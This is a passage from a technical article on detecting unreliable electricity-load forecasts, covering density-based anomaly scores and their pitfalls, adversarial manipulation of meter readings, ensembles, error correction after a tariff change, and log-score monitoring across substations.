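For example, suppose a substation's load has a probability density of 0.02 per megawatt at 20 megawatts and 0.01 at 60, so 60 looks more unusual. Switching to the natural logarithm of the load multiplies each density by the load, which gives 0.4 at 20 megawatts and 0.6 at 60. The lower load now looks more unusual, although nothing about the substation has changed.

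Le Lan and Dinh go further, showing that under weak conditions some reversible change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere. For a single quantity, one such change replaces each value with the probability of a lower one. In those coordinates, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any value from any other. They also show how to construct coordinates in which the densities match any chosen ranking of the values. They conclude that detecting anomalies by density requires an explicit assumption about which coordinates matter.

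Such an assumption is easier to justify for a load forecast than for an image. An operator who pays for errors in megawatts has a reason to use megawatts, and one who cares about percentage errors has a reason to use logarithms. RECOWN's switch to Fourier coefficients is also less of a concern, because the transform is linear and stretches all forecasts equally. But discarding the high-frequency coefficients removes information, which can change how the forecasts rank.

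### Tables, images and load curves

The reversal is rare in ordinary tabular data. Kim and colleagues trained a simple flow on the normal rows of 47 tabular datasets and used low density to find anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.86, the best of 14 methods. Only one dataset had an AUROC below 0.5 (0.47), meaning that its anomalies tended to get higher densities than its normal rows.

They also looked for "counterintuitive" failures and found none. To count as one, a dataset must have most rival methods beating the flow, and each of those must win by more than a set margin. A single narrower win disqualifies the dataset, so the AUROC figures are more informative.

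Kim and colleagues attribute the result to two properties of tables: they have fewer dimensions than images, and their columns are less correlated. Their analysis of dimensions starts from an identity. For a perfect density model of normal data P, the average log-density of normal data minus that of foreign data Q is

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. Foreign data get the higher density when they are so much less random than normal data that the difference in entropy outweighs the distance. In the example of the failed meter, the result is 1.13 − 1.61 = −0.48 per reading. With independent readings, the gap grows in proportion to their number.

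One test of this idea reduced images to fewer components. For a flow trained on the image collection CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. Using fewer dimensions therefore reduced the reversal but didn't eliminate it, because 0.35 is still below the 0.5 expected by chance.

RECOWN's context is more like an image than a table, because it contains 1,344 load readings and successive readings are strongly correlated. Most of the tables had fewer than 100 columns. The reassuring results for tables may therefore apply to a short list of summary features, such as last week's average load and volatility, but they are weak evidence that a density model of the raw readings would work as well.

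These experiments measure p(x), the density of an input, so they don't directly test RECOWN's score, which is the density of a forecast given its context. A forecast can have a high density in a very unlikely context, or a low density in a familiar one. But the experiments do show that a density can be high where the model had no relevant training data.

### Manipulated inputs

Someone who can alter meter readings can create contexts that lead to bad forecasts on purpose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six pretrained forecasters on eight datasets. They found that deliberate changes to the context could greatly increase the error or steer the forecast towards a chosen shape, such as a reversed trend.

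Attacks increased some models' errors far more than others'. On electricity data, attacks that used full knowledge of the model increased TimesFM's error by 27 times its original size, but increased the errors of three other models by only 18% to 31%. When the attacker could see only the forecasts, TimesFM's error rose by 145%, while the other five models' errors rose by 0% to 53%.

These are averages over several limits on the size of the changes. Each limit was a multiple of the context's variance, and on data with a variance of 1, the loosest limit let every reading move by a full standard deviation. Someone might notice changes that large. The most recent readings influenced the forecasts most, so they are the most important for an operator to verify.

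Zhang and colleagues mainly report forecast errors, so it's unclear whether the models' stated uncertainty would have given a warning. Research on classifiers suggests that it can't be relied on. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) introduces an attack that corrupts a classifier's confidence estimates without changing its answers, and leaves numerical predictions to future work. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that make a model overconfident from attacks that make it appear unreliable everywhere, so that staff ignore it. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes earlier attacks that cause a system to reject more of its right answers and accept more of its wrong ones, which someone who looks only at the answers wouldn't notice.

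Thoma and colleagues left RECOWN's robustness to such attacks for future work. Its design gives some cause for concern because the forecaster and the scoring model use the same context. Altering one reading affects both, so an attacker could in principle spoil the forecast while keeping its likelihood high. A check against separate measurements would be harder to evade. For example, the loads on a substation's outgoing cables should add up to the load on its transformer, apart from losses.

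### Checking the context separately

A range check on the inputs is the simplest protection against unfamiliar contexts. It would flag the 35 °C forecast whatever its density. But with many inputs, the ranges must be wide, or the check will flag too many ordinary forecasts. If each of 50 independent inputs falls outside its range 0.2% of the time, the check flags 9.5% of them. The check also misses new combinations of familiar values, such as a hot public holiday when hot days and holidays have only occurred separately.

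More elaborate checks use the network's internal features to measure how far a context is from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training doesn't require a network to learn the features these checks need. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and a distance based on its internal features separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. Similarly, a load forecaster may represent real and filled-in readings alike if it was never trained on a task that required distinguishing them.

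Density has a related weakness, which Li and colleagues demonstrate with two Gaussians. Familiar data have a mean of 0 and foreign data have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best density model of the familiar data is centred on 0, but it gives a foreign value of 0.5 a higher density than a familiar value of −1. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar data badly, yet it separates the two groups as well as possible because its density falls steadily across the range of both. Choosing that model would require knowing in advance where the foreign data lie.

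Part of this criticism matters less to an operator who wants to find bad forecasts. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a model is uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image, but the operator wants difficult contexts flagged even when they are familiar. The serious failure is confidence about a foreign image, and it was common. With scores based on the classifiers' outputs, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average.

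Training on examples of unfamiliar data helped when those examples resembled the foreign data that came later. But a classifier trained to be uncertain about a large collection of foreign images became more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Training a forecaster to be uncertain about every unusual week might likewise worsen its forecasts for unusual weeks that it could have handled.

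### Ensembles

The networks in an ensemble may extrapolate in different directions, and their disagreement would then reveal an unfamiliar context. They can also agree on the wrong answer, particularly if they share assumptions. Suppose every member fits a straight line to n observations with a noise variance of 25. At a point d standard deviations from the average input, the variance of their predictions is about

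25(1 + d²)/n

Five standard deviations out, the disagreement is 6.5 with 100 observations and 0.065 with 10,000. It almost disappears as more data from familiar conditions are added, even though the true relationship may curve just beyond the range of the data.

Li and colleagues make this argument in general and support it with an experiment in which they trained only the last, linear layer of an image classifier and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As the training data grew, that uncertainty shrank, and detection of foreign images worsened towards the level of a single model. The argument is weaker for whole networks, which can make the same predictions on all the familiar data and still extrapolate differently. Ensembles are therefore worth trying on unfamiliar contexts, but not for detecting a new rule such as the tariff.

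### Adapting to recent outcomes

Once outcomes under the new tariff arrive, the operator can use them to correct the forecasts. A simple method subtracts the average error of the last n evenings. The table gives the resulting expected squared error in the tariff example, if errors on different evenings are independent apart from the 20-megawatt shift:

| Evenings averaged | Old tariff | After 3 evenings of the new tariff | After 7 evenings |
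|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25 | 425 | 425 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 7 | 29 | 159 | 29 |
| 30 | 26 | 350 | 261 |

A short average adapts quickly but adds noise when nothing has changed, while a long one adds almost no noise but takes a month to adapt. An operator who knows the date of the tariff change can avoid this trade-off by using a long average and restarting it on that date.

The scoring model also has to adapt, because it gives low likelihoods to corrected forecasts that differ from those it learned from. Until it has learned from the corrected forecasts, staff who check the lowest likelihoods first would spend their time on forecasts that someone has just corrected.

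### Tracking the log score as outcomes arrive

The log score comes too late to warn about a single forecast, but a run of bad scores can show that the model no longer fits. In the tariff example, the average score falls from −3.03 to −11.03, so one evening is nearly enough to detect the change. *Temporal-Conditioned Normalizing Flows for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Baumgartner, Langseth and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to each value as it arrives, computing its log-likelihood given the values before it.

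Small shifts take much longer to detect. If the mean moves by 2.5 megawatts, the average log score drops by only 0.125, while individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.71. The drop reaches three standard errors after about 290 outcomes. The average signed error would reach three standard errors after 36, because it keeps the direction of each error, which the log score discards.

A rise in the score can also be a sign of trouble. If the load becomes steadier and its standard deviation halves to 2.5 megawatts, the average log score rises to −2.65. The forecast distribution is now twice as wide as it should be, but an alarm that responds only to low scores will miss the problem.

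*Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga, 2026) reports a similar problem on synthetic data. Its flow turns each new value into numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian if the model still fits. In one series with three altered stretches, the log score detected a change in frequency but missed two changes in amplitude, whose values fell in regions of high density. A test of whether the recent numbers as a group still looked Gaussian detected all three.

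The group test's accuracy depends on how many values it covers. Windows of 20 values or fewer were usually too noisy, and windows of 200 or more diluted the altered stretches with normal data. A window of 64 gave the best area under the precision-recall curve, 82.1%, compared with 78.8% for the log score. On a benchmark of 1,080 mostly real series, however, the log score did better, scoring 0.41 on a related measure for single-variable series against the group test's 0.34. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that those data contain more isolated spikes, which a window averages away. A grid operator could use the log score to detect sudden failures and a windowed test to detect gradual changes.

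The new prices first apply at 5 PM on Tuesday. By then the forecasts for Tuesday and Wednesday evenings have already gone out, at 2 PM on Monday and 2 PM on Tuesday. Thursday's forecast is the first that can use Tuesday's outcome, so the two earlier forecasts will be wrong whatever the alarm rule.

Averaging errors across substations can reveal small shifts sooner. If the tariff moves the load at 100 substations by half a standard deviation each, and their errors are otherwise independent, the average error is five standard errors from zero after the first evening. But a wrong weather forecast also shifts the errors at many substations together. With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the same shift is only 1.1 standard errors, too small to distinguish from an ordinary bad evening.

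Watching each substation separately produces false alarms instead. Flagging every substation whose average is more than three standard errors above or below its normal value would produce 13 or 14 false alarms among 5,000 unchanged substations on a typical day, using up most of the twenty checks. For a planned change such as a tariff, the operator does better to put the affected substations on the list before the first evening, because the operator cannot yet identify them from their scores.
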